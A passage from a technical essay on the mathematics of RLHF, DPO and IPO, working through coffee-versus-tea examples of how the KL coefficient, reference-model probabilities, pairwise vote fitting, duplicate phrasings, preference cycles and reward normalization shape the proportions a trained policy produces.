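Xiao and colleagues use the term preference collapse in two ways. In their introduction, it means that the policy virtually ignores the minority preference. In their later analysis, it means that the policy takes on an extreme preference of the reference model, such as 99 to 1, which may be for the less popular response.

For example, in the first row of the earlier table, 70% of people prefer coffee, but the reference model suggests tea 99% of the time. At β = 1, the optimal policy still suggests tea 97.7% of the time, so its suggestions barely reflect the majority's preference.

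The two kinds of collapse need opposite changes to β. Raising β restores some variety when a small β has collapsed the policy onto the majority answer, at least with an even reference. It makes things worse when the policy has collapsed onto the reference's most likely answer, because the votes that could correct this then count for less. In that case, lowering β helps up to a point. With the 99 to 1 reference, coffee's share rises from 2.3% at β = 1 to 70% at β ≈ 0.16 and 98.0% at β = 0.1, where the policy has nearly collapsed onto the majority answer instead.

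You can't tell which collapse has happened from the trained policy alone. If 98% of its responses suggest coffee, the cause could be a small β, a reference that already suggested coffee most of the time, or both. To tell, you would need to know how people voted and how often the reference suggested coffee on the same prompt.

Xiao and colleagues suggest that stopping training early can somewhat reduce the reference's influence. That seems doubtful, because stopping early usually leaves the policy closer to the reference. Early stopping could limit the exaggeration caused by a small β, but it wouldn't remove the reference term, and they agree that it can't eliminate the problem.

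### How lopsided real reference models are

This effect matters in practice because real reference policies can strongly favor one response over another. Xiao and colleagues sampled two responses to each prompt in a dataset and divided the first response's probability under the reference policy by the combined probability of both. For both models they tested, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, this fraction was usually close to 0 or 1. The reward model's predicted preferences for the same pairs were spread much more evenly.

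They say the exact cause is unclear but suggest that length may explain it. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it generally shrinks exponentially as the response gets longer. Suppose two responses are equally probable except that one continues for another twenty tokens, each with a probability of 0.5. Those tokens divide its probability by 2^20, or about a million, so its reference log-odds against the shorter response are −13.9.

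Human preferences have little effect on a probability gap that large. If 70% of people prefer the longer response, the optimal policy at β = 1 produces it about once for every 450,000 times it produces the shorter one. At β = 0.1, the longer response gets 0.5% of the pair's combined probability, and matching the 70% preference requires a β of about 0.058. The assumed token probability of 0.5 is also high. The Llama-2-7B models that Xiao and colleagues trained with the ordinary KL penalty had a perplexity of about 5, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.2. At that probability, twenty extra tokens divide the response's probability by about a hundred trillion.

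Chen and colleagues provide some evidence that length matters. In their tests of four open chat models on AlpacaFarm, the models gave the preferred response the higher probability in only 40% to 42% of pairs, which is below chance. Adjusting the probabilities for length raised the figure to 53% or 54%. They cite earlier work showing that people usually prefer the longer response, which would explain why the raw probabilities so often favor the response people rejected. The adjustment helps diagnose the problem but doesn't provide a better policy, because, as they note, it is unclear how to sample from length-adjusted probabilities.

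Length probably isn't the whole explanation, because two long responses of equal length can still have very different probabilities. Suppose both responses have 100 tokens, and each token's log-probability varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between the two totals then has a standard deviation of about 14, and in roughly three-quarters of such pairs, one response is more than 99 times as probable as the other. The independence assumption is crude, but the calculation shows that we should expect fractions near 0 or 1 for any long texts.

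Reference log-odds of this size would explain why only a very small coefficient reverses the reference's order. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) started from a Mistral model that gave the better response the higher probability in 43.5% of pairs. DPO raised that share to only 49.5% at β = 0.1, but to 70.4% at β = 0.005.

These figures all compare two particular texts. A model has a great many ways to recommend coffee at length, so it may recommend coffee often even if any one long recommendation has a tiny probability.

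### When raters favor likely text

The log-odds formula treats the vote and the reference as separate terms, but people may partly vote for whatever text is most probable under the reference. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls raters' tendency to favor familiar and predictable text "typicality bias". The paper draws on psychological research which found that people like things more after seeing them often and judge text as more truthful when it is easy to process.

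They model the reward as the sum of a response's real usefulness and its log-probability under the reference:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π_ref(y)

Here α measures how much raters favor typical text. (The full model has a noise term as well, but it depends only on the prompt and cancels out.) When this reward goes into the formula for the optimal policy, the second part becomes another power of the reference probability:

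π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × e^(r_true(y)/β)

In log-odds, the reference term is now multiplied by 1 + α/β. The original formula still holds for the votes as people cast them, but those votes now partly reflect the reference model's skew, and dividing by β amplifies that part along with the rest.

Suppose people find coffee and tea equally useful, and the reference model suggests coffee 60% of the time. Without typicality bias, votes split evenly, and the policy keeps the 60 to 40 ratio at every positive β. With a typicality bias of α = 0.57, coffee gets 55.8% of the votes just because it is the more typical answer. The optimal policy then suggests coffee 65.4% of the time at β = 1 and 93.8% at β = 0.1, because a smaller β amplifies coffee's slight advantage.

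*Verbalized Sampling* estimated the value 0.57 from HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored responses for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, the more probable response tended to receive the higher helpfulness score. The estimate of α was 0.57 with probabilities from the base version of Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with those from GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. A response's predicted chance of winning was 17 to 19 percentage points higher when it was one standard deviation more typical than its rival than when it was one standard deviation less typical.

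These estimates can't be used directly in the exponent for long texts, because the regression used the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text. If both responses have 100 tokens, the average is a hundredth of the total, so an α of 0.57 becomes 0.0057. At β = 0.1, the exponent is then about 1.06, compared with 6.7 if 0.57 were used directly. For two responses whose total log-probabilities differ by 14, raising the exponent from 1 to 1.06 adds about 0.8 to the log-odds, while a 70 to 30 vote adds 8.5 at the same β. The effect could be much larger for answers of one or two words, or at a β of 0.01.

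It is also debatable how much of the measured effect is bias. The main comparison matches responses only on correctness. Text that is more probable under a base model may also be clearer or better organized, and a rater who rewards clarity isn't making a mistake. When the team used all 28,283 pairs and controlled for differences in correctness, α was still between 0.46 and 0.49, but this analysis doesn't separate bias from a preference for clarity either.

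A second test compared five base models with the labels in four preference datasets. The models gave the preferred response the higher probability in about 52% to 62% of pairs. The paper reports a margin over chance of 4 to 12 points, but its lowest plotted value is 51.6%. One dataset, UltraFeedback, has labels from GPT-4 instead of people, so agreement there is little evidence about human psychology. The rates are higher than those Chen and colleagues found with unadjusted probabilities, possibly because the two teams handled length differently, although they also used different models and datasets.

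Good evidence shows that raters favor typical text, at least on HelpSteer, but the evidence is weaker for Zhang and colleagues' claim that this preference is central to the loss of variety. If they are right, better reward modeling won't solve the problem. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve the preference for conventional responses, and that larger preference datasets don't remove it. It also found that a loss of variety isn't inevitable, since some models produced more varied output than the data they were meant to imitate.

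### Whether the reference's influence is a bias

Xiao and colleagues call the reference's influence an algorithmic bias. It is a bias in the statistical sense, because the policy misses the preference proportions even with a perfect reward model, so collecting more votes doesn't remove it. They argue that developers haven't yet aligned the reference with human preferences, and that the KL penalty passes the reference's biases on to the trained policy.

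Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the same formula as a rational update. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of a hypothesis after seeing evidence equal its log-odds beforehand (the prior) plus a term for the strength of the evidence. The log-odds formula has the same structure, with the reference as the prior and the vote divided by β as the evidence. On this view, a policy that suggests coffee 20.6% of the time has made no error, because it started at 10% and moved by the right amount for evidence that favors coffee 7 to 3.

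A simple procedure gives the same number. If we draw 100 suggestions from the reference, about 10 will be for coffee and 90 for tea. We show each one to a random person, who accepts coffee with a probability of 70% and tea with a probability of 30%. About 7 coffee suggestions and 27 tea suggestions are accepted, so coffee makes up 7/34 of the accepted suggestions, or 20.6%. If two people must independently accept each suggestion, coffee makes up 37.7%, which is the result at β = 0.5. In general, 1/β is the number of people who must all accept a suggestion.

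*Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) uses this interpretation to explain why the objective has a KL penalty. With the penalty, maximizing the objective amounts to approximating the posterior through variational inference, a standard technique. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that a strong penalty corresponds to a modest update. But it cautions that the mathematical result describes training that has converged, and likely won't hold exactly when developers rely on early stopping to keep the policy near the reference.

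The two sides agree on the formula but disagree about which distribution the policy should match. Xiao and colleagues want the policy to reproduce the proportions in which people prefer the responses. Under the Bayesian interpretation, the target is the reference model's distribution, reweighted by people's preferences. Measurements can show how far a trained policy is from either target, but not which target is right.

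Calling the reference's influence a bias assumes that the votes are a complete account of the right proportions for that prompt. You then need another way to keep the text fluent, since the votes compare finished responses and cover only a tiny fraction of possible texts. Xiao and colleagues found that their pure matching objective produced unreadable text, and their practical version uses the reference again to identify natural responses.

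If you call the reference a prior, you assume that its probabilities are a sensible starting point. That is plausible for grammar and facts. It is harder to defend for a choice of drink, where the reference may favor tea only because its training text mentions tea more often. It is hardest to defend for length, because adding twenty ordinary tokens can make a response a million times less probable, regardless of how good it is.

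If the prior represents a belief about what people like, it should lose influence as votes accumulate, as it does in an ordinary Bayesian estimate of how many people prefer coffee. But in RLHF, a hundred votes and a million votes that split 70 to 30 produce the same reward difference, so the reference has the same influence in both cases. We therefore can't use the Bayesian interpretation to justify the reference by saying it matters only while votes are scarce.

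Bayes' rule also requires that the evidence not repeat information already in the prior. Typicality bias violates this condition because part of each vote reflects how probable the text is under the reference model, and the update counts that probability again. Raising the reference to the power 1 + α/β is therefore a mistake on the Bayesian view as well, if α measures bias and not some quality that makes typical text more useful.

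## Why proportions over responses differ from proportions over opinions

The odds formula compares the probabilities of two complete texts. But few people who vote for coffee care whether the model writes "I would suggest coffee" or "How about a coffee?", so we usually want to know how often it recommends coffee in any wording. That frequency is the sum of the optimal policy's probabilities over every text that recommends coffee, and likewise for tea.

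Suppose for now that all the coffee texts have the same reward, and so do all the tea texts. The factor e^(r/β) is then the same for every text in a group and comes outside the sum. What remains inside is the total probability that the reference policy gives to the group, or its reference mass:

opinion odds = (reference mass of coffee / reference mass of tea) × (preference odds)^(1/β)

This is the earlier formula with the reference's total for each opinion in place of its probability for one text.

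### Counting phrasings

Suppose the model has 3 ways to suggest coffee and 30 ways to suggest tea, and the reference model gives all 33 texts the same probability. The reference model is then 10 times as likely to suggest tea as coffee. If 70% of people prefer coffee, the policy's odds of suggesting coffee over tea at β = 1 are 7/3 × 1/10, or about 0.23, so it suggests coffee only 18.9% of the time.

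Each coffee text is still 7/3 times as probable as each tea text, the same ratio as in the votes. The policy also meets Xiao and colleagues' definition of preference matching, because their softmax runs over all possible responses. Tea has the larger total share only because the model has more ways to suggest it. Lowering β raises coffee's share to 35.3% at β = 0.5, 70% at about β = 0.27, and 99.8% at β = 0.1. Matching a different vote would need a different β, as with any skewed reference.

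In the earlier examples, a uniform reference at β = 1 reproduced every vote because each opinion had only one text. A reference uniform over all token strings would be a poor choice, since nearly all of them are gibberish. Xiao and colleagues' practical version of matching excludes gibberish but still counts every fluent phrasing separately.

To reproduce the vote at β = 1, the reference only has to give the two opinions equal mass, however that mass is divided among the texts. For example, it could give each of the 3 coffee texts a probability of 1/6 and each of the 30 tea texts 1/60. The policy then suggests coffee 70% of the time, but each coffee text has a probability of 23.3% and each tea text has 1%, a ratio of about 23 to 1 instead of the vote's 7 to 3. When opinions have different numbers of phrasings, a policy can match the votes over opinions or over texts, but not both.

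Requiring equal mass on each opinion is much weaker than requiring uniformity, since it sets one condition for each opinion instead of one for each text. A reference can meet it even with the lopsided text probabilities described in the previous section. You can estimate the reference mass on each opinion by sampling a few hundred responses and counting the recommendations, although you have to decide how to count answers like "coffee, or tea if it's late". The masses may not be equal, but a measured imbalance between opinions is better evidence of a problem than an imbalance between two texts.

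### When some phrasings score higher

Rewards usually vary within an opinion, because some recommendations are clearer or more charming than others. Each opinion then has an effective reward that depends on β:

R(opinion) = β ln E[e^(r(y)/β)]

The log-odds between two opinions equal the log of the ratio of their probabilities under the reference model, plus 1/β times the difference in their effective rewards. When β is large, an opinion's effective reward is close to the average reward of texts that express it, sampled from the reference model. As β approaches zero, the opinion's effective reward approaches the reward of its highest-reward text.

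Suppose the reference policy gives coffee and tea equal probability, and every coffee text has a reward of 0.847. Tea has ten equally likely texts. Nine have a reward of 0, and one unusually good text has a reward of 1.5. If people compare a random coffee text with a random tea text, coffee wins 66.4% of the time. The table gives coffee's total share in the optimal policy, with and without the good tea text.

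| Rewards of the tea texts | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten at 0 | 60.4% | 70% | 84.5% | 98.6% | 99.98% |
| Nine at 0, one at 1.5 | 57.9% | 63.4% | 65.2% | 27.6% | 1.4% |

At β = 0.1, the one good text makes the policy recommend tea 98.6% of the time, nearly always in the same words. The small β causes preference collapse, but toward the drink that most people voted against. When each opinion had a single text, a small β always amplified the majority's choice.

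An opinion with more phrasings has an advantage here too, even if the reference masses are equal. If rewards within each opinion are normally distributed, the best of 30 texts scores about 2.0 standard deviations above average, and the best of 3 only about 0.8. With a standard deviation of 1, that gap of about 1.2 is larger than the 0.847 that separates coffee from tea in the vote. The reward model may also overrate the highest-scoring text, and that error then determines which opinion the model expresses.

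### Luce's choice axiom and the two buses

Choice theorists faced the problem of duplicate options long before language models. In 1959, the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is available. The softmax has this property, so the odds of coffee against tea stayed at 7 to 3 when juice was added.

In the standard objection to Luce's axiom, commuters are equally likely to drive or take a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. The axiom keeps the odds of car against red bus at 1 to 1, and the two buses are equally attractive, so each option gets a third. This implies that a sixth of all commuters would stop driving just because the bus now comes in a second color. It is more sensible to predict that half would still drive and the other half would divide between the two buses.

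Adding a second response that suggests tea has the same effect as adding the blue bus. With a uniform reference and β = 1, it lowers coffee's share from 70% to 53.8%, and a third tea response lowers it to 43.8%. The axiom is reasonable when the new option is juice, a different drink, but the softmax treats another sentence about tea the same way. Economists avoid the problem by modeling the choice between car and bus first, then the choice of color. The equivalent for a language model is to set proportions over opinions and use the reference model's probabilities for the wording of each opinion.

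### First choices and pairwise votes

Even with one text per opinion, matching pairwise votes can give proportions that differ from people's favorites. Suppose response A suggests coffee, C suggests tea, and B offers a choice of either. People rank them as follows:

- 40% prefer A, then B, then C.
- 35% prefer C, then B, then A.
- 25% prefer B, then C, then A.

The first-choice shares are 40% for A, 25% for B and 35% for C. A reward model trains on pairwise comparisons, not on these shares. In those comparisons, 60% of people prefer B to A, 60% prefer C to A, and 65% prefer B to C.

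No set of Bradley–Terry strengths fits all three results. B's odds are 3 to 2 against A and 13 to 7 against C, which would make A stronger than C, yet most people prefer C to A. When people compare each pair equally often, the best fit instead has to reproduce each response's average win rate. Halpern and colleagues derive this condition and trace it to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. Strengths of 0.245 for A, 0.454 for B and 0.301 for C satisfy it:

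| Pair | People who prefer the first | Fitted prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 40% | 35.1% |
| A over C | 40% | 44.9% |
| B over C | 65% | 60.1% |

Each response has the same average win rate in both columns (40% for A, 62.5% for B and 47.5% for C), so the errors on its two pairs must cancel. Every pair is therefore off by the same amount, 4.9 points.

With a uniform reference and β = 1, the policy's probabilities equal the strengths, so it gives A about 25% of the time, B 45% and C 30%. B is the most common response even though it was the favorite of the smallest group. At β = 0.1, the policy gives B 98.2% of the time.

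B gains because nobody ranks it last. People who rank B second add nothing to its first-choice count, but in a pairwise count each of them gives B a vote over the response they like least. More people rank A first than any other response, but 60% rank it last, so it loses their votes in both of its pairs. Halpern and colleagues note the classic criticism that such averaging can favor bland responses over distinctive ones that divide people. If that also holds for chat assistants, the standard fit favors answers that hedge.

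Better fitting can't recover the first-choice shares, because the pairwise votes don't determine them. A second population could have 20% of people ranking the responses ABC, 20% BAC, 25% BCA, 20% CAB and 15% CBA. All three pairwise votes would be the same as before, but the first-choice shares would be 20% for A, 45% for B and 35% for C. Any method that uses only the pairwise proportions can't distinguish the two populations. The rankings that Ouyang's team collected record each labeler's favorite, but splitting them into pairs hides it.

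Whether this is a fault depends on what the policy should match. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) propose a target called group preference matching. They divide people into groups whose votes each fit a Bradley–Terry model, find the matching proportions for each group, and average them by group size. They prove that this average doesn't depend on how people are grouped, and that the standard reward fit can fail to match it. In practice, they suggest approximating the target by first-choice shares, which are 40, 25 and 35 here.

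Reaching the target would require replacing the vote shares in the reward model's loss with shares computed from the target. A's share against B would be 40/(40 + 25), or 61.5%, so the reward model would learn to score A above B, although 60% of people prefer B. This makes sense if the aim is to represent responses in proportion to how many people like each one best, but it's hard to defend if the aim is to give responses that most people would choose over the alternatives, since B beats both rivals by a clear majority.

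### Which pairs people compare

If the Bradley–Terry model were true, it wouldn't matter which pairs people compared, as long as the comparisons connected all the responses. When the model is false, the fitted rewards depend on the choice of pairs. The table gives the resulting policies for the first population above, again with a uniform reference and β = 1.

| Pairs that people compare | A | B | C |
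|---|---|---|---|
| All three, equally often | 24.5% | 45.4% | 30.1% |
| A–B and B–C only | 30.2% | 45.3% | 24.4% |
| A–B and A–C only | 25.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| A–C and B–C only | 18.9% | 52.7% | 28.4% |

In the second row, A overtakes C although 60% of people prefer C. People's opinions are the same in both rows, and collecting more votes on the same pairs wouldn't make the rows' results converge.

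Duplicate texts have the same effect, because they change how often each opinion appears in the comparisons. Suppose the comparisons include five phrasings of B instead of one, and people compare every pair of texts equally often. A beats B in 40% of their comparisons and C beats B in 35%, so each extra phrasing of B helps A relative to C. With four phrasings of B, A and C tie in average win rate, and with five, A gets the higher reward.

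Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) study this problem in general in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*. They define approximate clones as responses that are very close by some measure of distance and that every annotator values almost equally. A method is robust if adding a close enough clone changes the rewards of the existing responses by as little as you like and gives the clone nearly the same reward as the original. They prove that the standard fit, with a small penalty on large rewards, is not robust.

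Their remedy gives each response a weight equal to the fraction of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other candidate. It then multiplies the loss for each pair by both responses' weights. In their example, three responses sit at corners of a square and have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third gives those two responses weights of 0.025 and 0.395, while the other two fall only to 0.34 and 0.24. The copy mostly shares the original's influence instead of adding to it. They also prove that the weighted fit is robust.

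Procaccia and colleagues also ran a small test with the prompt "Describe Paris". OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding clones to the data moved the highest average reward from romance to art under the standard fit, but barely changed the rewards under the weighted one. The test shows that the failure can happen with ordinary text and a neural reward model, but doesn't measure how often it happens. They also say that real answers to such a prompt may not divide so sharply by topic.

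The weighted fit also depends on the measure of distance, so, as Halpern and colleagues observe, it replaces the problem of finding duplicates with that of deciding which responses count as close. It doesn't solve the problem of the two buses either, because it fixes the reward without balancing the reference policy's probability across opinions. A robust method gives a clone the same reward as the original, so if the reference policy is uniform over texts, the extra phrasing still takes probability from other opinions.

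When developers draw the comparison pairs from the reference policy, that policy can influence the result twice. Its probabilities multiply the final probabilities, as before, and they also determine which responses are compared with each other during reward model training.

In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) analyze this dependence for identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO. IPO's formula for the optimal policy uses the difference between two responses' average win rates in place of the preference log-odds. For any number of responses above two, they construct preferences with a clear majority order in which the choice of sampling distribution can put the best response in any position except last. When a majority prefers one response to each of the others, some sampling distribution puts that response first, but no single distribution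 does so for all such preferences.

If the preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model, IPO keeps the responses in the right order under any sampling distribution, but the proportions can still change. Sampling the popular responses more heavily widens the gaps between them, under a condition that the paper argues is common when there are a few good responses and many poor ones. Sampling can therefore affect how much of the minority's share is preserved, even when it can't change which response is most probable.

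### Majorities that form a cycle

The circle of three drinks, in which each drink beats the next 70 to 30, is an extreme case of the Bradley–Terry model being false. A cycle can arise even if every person is consistent. If a third of people rank the drinks coffee > tea > juice, a third tea > juice > coffee, and a third juice > coffee > tea, then each drink beats the next by two to one. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* proves that proportions can match every pairwise vote only when the votes fit a Bradley–Terry model, so no policy can match these votes.

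The equal rewards that the standard fit produces here are reasonable, because nothing distinguishes the three drinks, and each is the favorite of a third of the population. A lopsided cycle gives a stranger result. Suppose 40% of people rank three responses ABC, 40% CAB and 20% BCA. Then 80% prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. The fit predicts that A beats B with 63%, that C beats B with 57%, and that A beats C with 57%. It reverses two of the three majorities, because any single ranking has to break the cycle somewhere and the fit follows average win rates. (Halpern and colleagues also survey maximal lotteries, voting rules that return a lottery over responses, as a different approach.)

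It isn't clear how often real preferences form cycles. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* cites a result that, with only three labelers, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. But this result counts a cycle anywhere among very many responses, which is much more likely than a cycle among the few that matter for a given prompt. Chen, He and colleagues built preferences from HelpSteer ratings and obtained 118 cyclic cases and 4,924 with a strong consistent order. These counts don't show how often cycles occur naturally either, because the team filtered the cases and chose a rating criterion at random for each pair, which can itself create cycles.

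*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* shows that if every pair of responses gets exactly one label, as is usual in practice, and one response wins all its comparisons, the fit gives that response the highest reward. The paper presents this as an explanation for RLHF's practical success. But the winner in the labels may not be the population's winner. In the earlier population, where B beats A with 60% and C with 65%, drawing one independent vote for each of the three pairs makes B the winner only 39% of the time. The votes form a cycle 24% of the time, although the population's majority preferences don't. And when the labels do form a consistent order, minimizing the loss increases the reward differences without limit, so the fit can recover the order but not the proportions.

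Cycles cause further trouble when developers train in rounds, using each new policy to generate the next round's responses. Chen, He and colleagues show that, with a symmetric cycle of three responses, an even split is a fixed point of IPO training but can be unstable. Suppose each response beats the next 70% of the time, the reference is fixed and uniform, and all responses are drawn from the latest policy. The even split then becomes unstable when β falls below about 0.115, and the policy keeps shifting from one response to the next. If the developers also replace the reference with the latest policy each round, the even split is unstable at every β. These thresholds don't carry over directly to RLHF, because IPO's β divides win rates instead of log-odds, but they report similar behavior for DPO.

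## Reward scale and the coefficients used in practice

Every share calculated so far assumes that rewards are log-odds, so that a gap of 0.847 stands for a 70 to 30 vote. The policy objective doesn't require those units. If a developer multiplies every reward by s and leaves β alone, the odds formula becomes

policy log-odds = reference log-odds + s × (preference log-odds)/β

Multiplying the rewards by s has the same effect as dividing the KL coefficient β by s. With an even reference policy, β = 1 therefore reproduces the vote only if s = 1.

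Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) note in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the Bradley–Terry reward can be read as an Elo score, the rating used in chess. Elo points differ from log-odds only in scale, with 400 points representing odds of 10 to 1, so a 70 to 30 vote corresponds to a gap of about 147 points. With rewards on this scale, the policy reproduces the 70 to 30 split when β is about 174, but at β = 1 it would almost never suggest tea, the minority choice.

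The KL divergence between the trained policy and the reference doesn't depend on the reward's units, so it is easier to compare across projects than β. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, much research on the method studies how best to use a "KL budget", a given distance from the initial model. With two drinks and an even reference, a divergence of 0.082 means a 70 to 30 split whatever reward produced it, though either drink could have the 70. The divergence is less informative for long texts because it adds up changes in wording as well as any change in opinion.

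### When normalizing rewards changes the exponent

Developers often rescale rewards to keep training stable. A common method, whitening, subtracts the average reward of a batch of responses and divides by the batch's standard deviation. Subtracting a constant doesn't affect the optimal policy, but the division does. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) shows that the division changes the effective KL coefficient from β to β times the standard deviation.

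Suppose the rewards are in log-odds, the reference is even, β is 0.5, and the first batch has a standard deviation of 2. The effective coefficient is 0.5 × 2 = 1, so training moves the policy toward suggesting coffee 70% of the time. As the policy stops producing poor responses, the rewards in each batch become more alike. If their standard deviation falls to 0.5, the effective coefficient falls to 0.25 and the exponent is 4, so training now moves the policy toward 96.7% coffee, even though the developer never changed β. The standard deviation also reflects differences between prompts, so adding a few unrelated prompts with extreme rewards would strengthen the penalty on the drink prompt.

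*Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a simulation to show how a change in the reward's weight relative to the penalty can go unnoticed. The simulation multiplied this weight by factors from 1/16 to 64. With factors above 1, the rescaled objective kept rising, but the original objective peaked at around step 70 and then fell. With factors below 1, the reward leveled off much lower because the penalty was too strong.

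The optimum can depend on whether a developer normalizes the reward before or after subtracting the KL penalty. If the developer subtracts the penalty first and then divides the total by its standard deviation, the division scales both parts equally and doesn't change the optimum. GRPO instead divides only the reward. It samples a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and applies the KL penalty separately (*f-GRPO and Beyond*, 2026).

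When there are only two possible rewards, this removes all information about the size of the majority. If half the sampled responses suggest coffee and half suggest tea, the coffee responses score +1 and the tea responses −1, whether people voted 51 to 49 or 99 to 1 for coffee. Other mixes of responses give different scores, but those don't depend on the size of coffee's lead either, so no single β can reproduce both votes. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) finds more generally that GRPO settles on policies that combine preferences with the reference in a fundamentally different way from RLHF.

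Developers can also change the exponent by updating the reference. If they train to the optimum, make the result the new reference and train again with the same reward, each round multiplies the odds by the same factor. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that k rounds at β have the same optimum as one round at β/k. For the 70 to 30 vote, three rounds at β = 1 give coffee 92.7%. In the paper's experiments, the equivalence held for the reward model's score, but a separate measure of true reward was significantly higher with resetting the reference than with using a smaller β.

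### How fitting changes the scale

Fitting the reward model can change the scale of the rewards even if nobody rescales them on purpose. Suppose three people label each pair of responses, and each has a 70% chance of preferring coffee. All three agree 37% of the time. When they agree, the observed odds for that pair are infinite, so the loss on it keeps falling as the reward gap in favor of the chosen response grows. If each pair has only one label, this happens for every pair.

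Azar and colleagues point out that the KL penalty cannot correct an infinite reward gap. The gap divided by β is still infinite, so the optimal policy gives the losing response zero probability at every positive β. This can happen even when the true preference is 80 to 20, if the few available labels all agree.

A real reward model doesn't reach infinite gaps, because it shares its weights across pairs and developers stop or regularize its training. Xiao and colleagues say that reward models typically overfit their comparisons, while Azar and colleagues say that they underfit them when the labels are unanimous. Both can be right about the same model. Suppose the single label on a pair favors coffee, and the fitted gap is 3. That gap underfits the label, which only an infinite gap would fit exactly, but it is much larger than 0.847, the gap that matches the population's 70% preference for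 coffee. At β = 1 with an even reference, the policy would suggest coffee 95.3% of the time.

In an appendix, Xiao and colleagues say that any β other than 1 introduces a bias if the reward model is perfect, but that β can serve as a calibration parameter if the reward model is wrong. Dividing the whole objective by β leaves the optimum unchanged and turns the reward into r/β, so choosing β amounts to choosing the reward's scale. If overfitting doubles every reward gap, β = 2 restores the correct proportions.

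The argument is sound, but it doesn't justify the small coefficients that developers use. Overfitting exaggerates the gaps, so correcting for it requires a β above 1. A β of 0.1 would be right only if every gap were a tenth of its proper size, so that the reward model predicted 52% for coffee when 70% of people preferred it. The reward models that Bai's team at Anthropic tested were close to the logistic curve or slightly under-confident, so their gaps were much larger than a tenth of the proper size.

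A single β can also correct only an error that multiplies every reward gap by the same factor. Overfitting increases the gap more for a pair with unanimous labels than for one with mixed labels, and dividing both gaps by β doesn't restore their original ratio.

Xiao and colleagues define a match using the reward model's preference probabilities, which they compute from r/β rather than r. With an even reference, the optimal policy matches those probabilities at every β, however far they are from the votes. Under this definition, as they say, β has a relatively minor effect. To find out whether a policy matches people, you have to compare the rewards with votes that the reward model didn't train on. If the log-odds of those votes are k times the reward gap, and the reference is even, the matching coefficient is 1/k.

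### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) avoids a separate reward model and therefore fixes the units. It starts from the expression for the reward in terms of the optimal policy:

r(y) = β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z

The term with Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so it disappears from the difference between two rewards. DPO puts this difference into the Bradley–Terry loss. For each pair in which people preferred y_w to y_l, the loss is

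−ln σ(β ln(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β ln(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)))

The policy now does the reward model's job, and ordinary supervised training on the comparisons replaces reinforcement learning. In the reward-model loss from the first section, the best gap for a 70 to 30 vote was 0.847. The same calculation applies here, with β times the change in the policy's log-odds in place of the reward gap:

β × (policy log-odds − reference log-odds) = preference log-odds

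Dividing by β gives the odds formula, with the same exponent of 1/β. Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum even if people's choices don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, as long as the fitted rewards are finite.

In DPO, nobody can rescale the reward independently of the policy, so β = 0.1 does mean an exponent of 10 on the fitted preference odds. But most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so the fitted odds can be much more extreme than the population's. Azar and colleagues argue that DPO is more exposed to this problem than RLHF, because an underfitted reward model limits how far the policy moves in RLHF, and DPO has no separate reward model. They tested DPO on three options with one label per pair, in which a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c. After 18,000 training steps, the policy chose a nearly always at every coefficient they tried.

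A language model trained by DPO can also learn people's preferences without making the preferred responses more likely than the rejected ones. In a Tulu 2 chat model, Liu and colleagues found that the reward computed from the trained and reference policies ranked 76.3% of human-labeled pairs correctly, but the trained policy gave the better response the higher probability in only 46.2% of them. The reward measures how much training changed a response's probability, while the trained policy's ranking also depends on the reference policy's probabilities, which often favor the worse response.

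### Identity preference optimization

Azar and colleagues designed identity preference optimization (IPO) so that the KL penalty would still constrain the policy when labels are unanimous. IPO rewards a response for its probability of winning a comparison instead of its log-odds of winning. The probability can't exceed 1, so the reward can't become infinite. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the optimal policy, which multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(average win rate / τ), where τ is IPO's KL coefficient.

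For two responses, you can derive the result from IPO's training loss. Let h be the policy's log-odds for coffee minus the reference's. Each vote for coffee adds a loss of (h − 1/(2τ))², and each vote for tea adds (h + 1/(2τ))². A squared loss is smallest at the average of its targets. If a share p of people vote for coffee, that average is p/(2τ) − (1 − p)/(2τ), so

policy log-odds = reference log-odds + (p − ½)/τ

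Azar and colleagues show that when preferences are unanimous (p = 1) and the reference is even, coffee's share is σ(0.5/τ), which matches the formula. At τ = 1 coffee gets 62.2%, and raising τ brings the policy as close to the reference as the developer wants. DPO's optimum would be 100% coffee at any coefficient.

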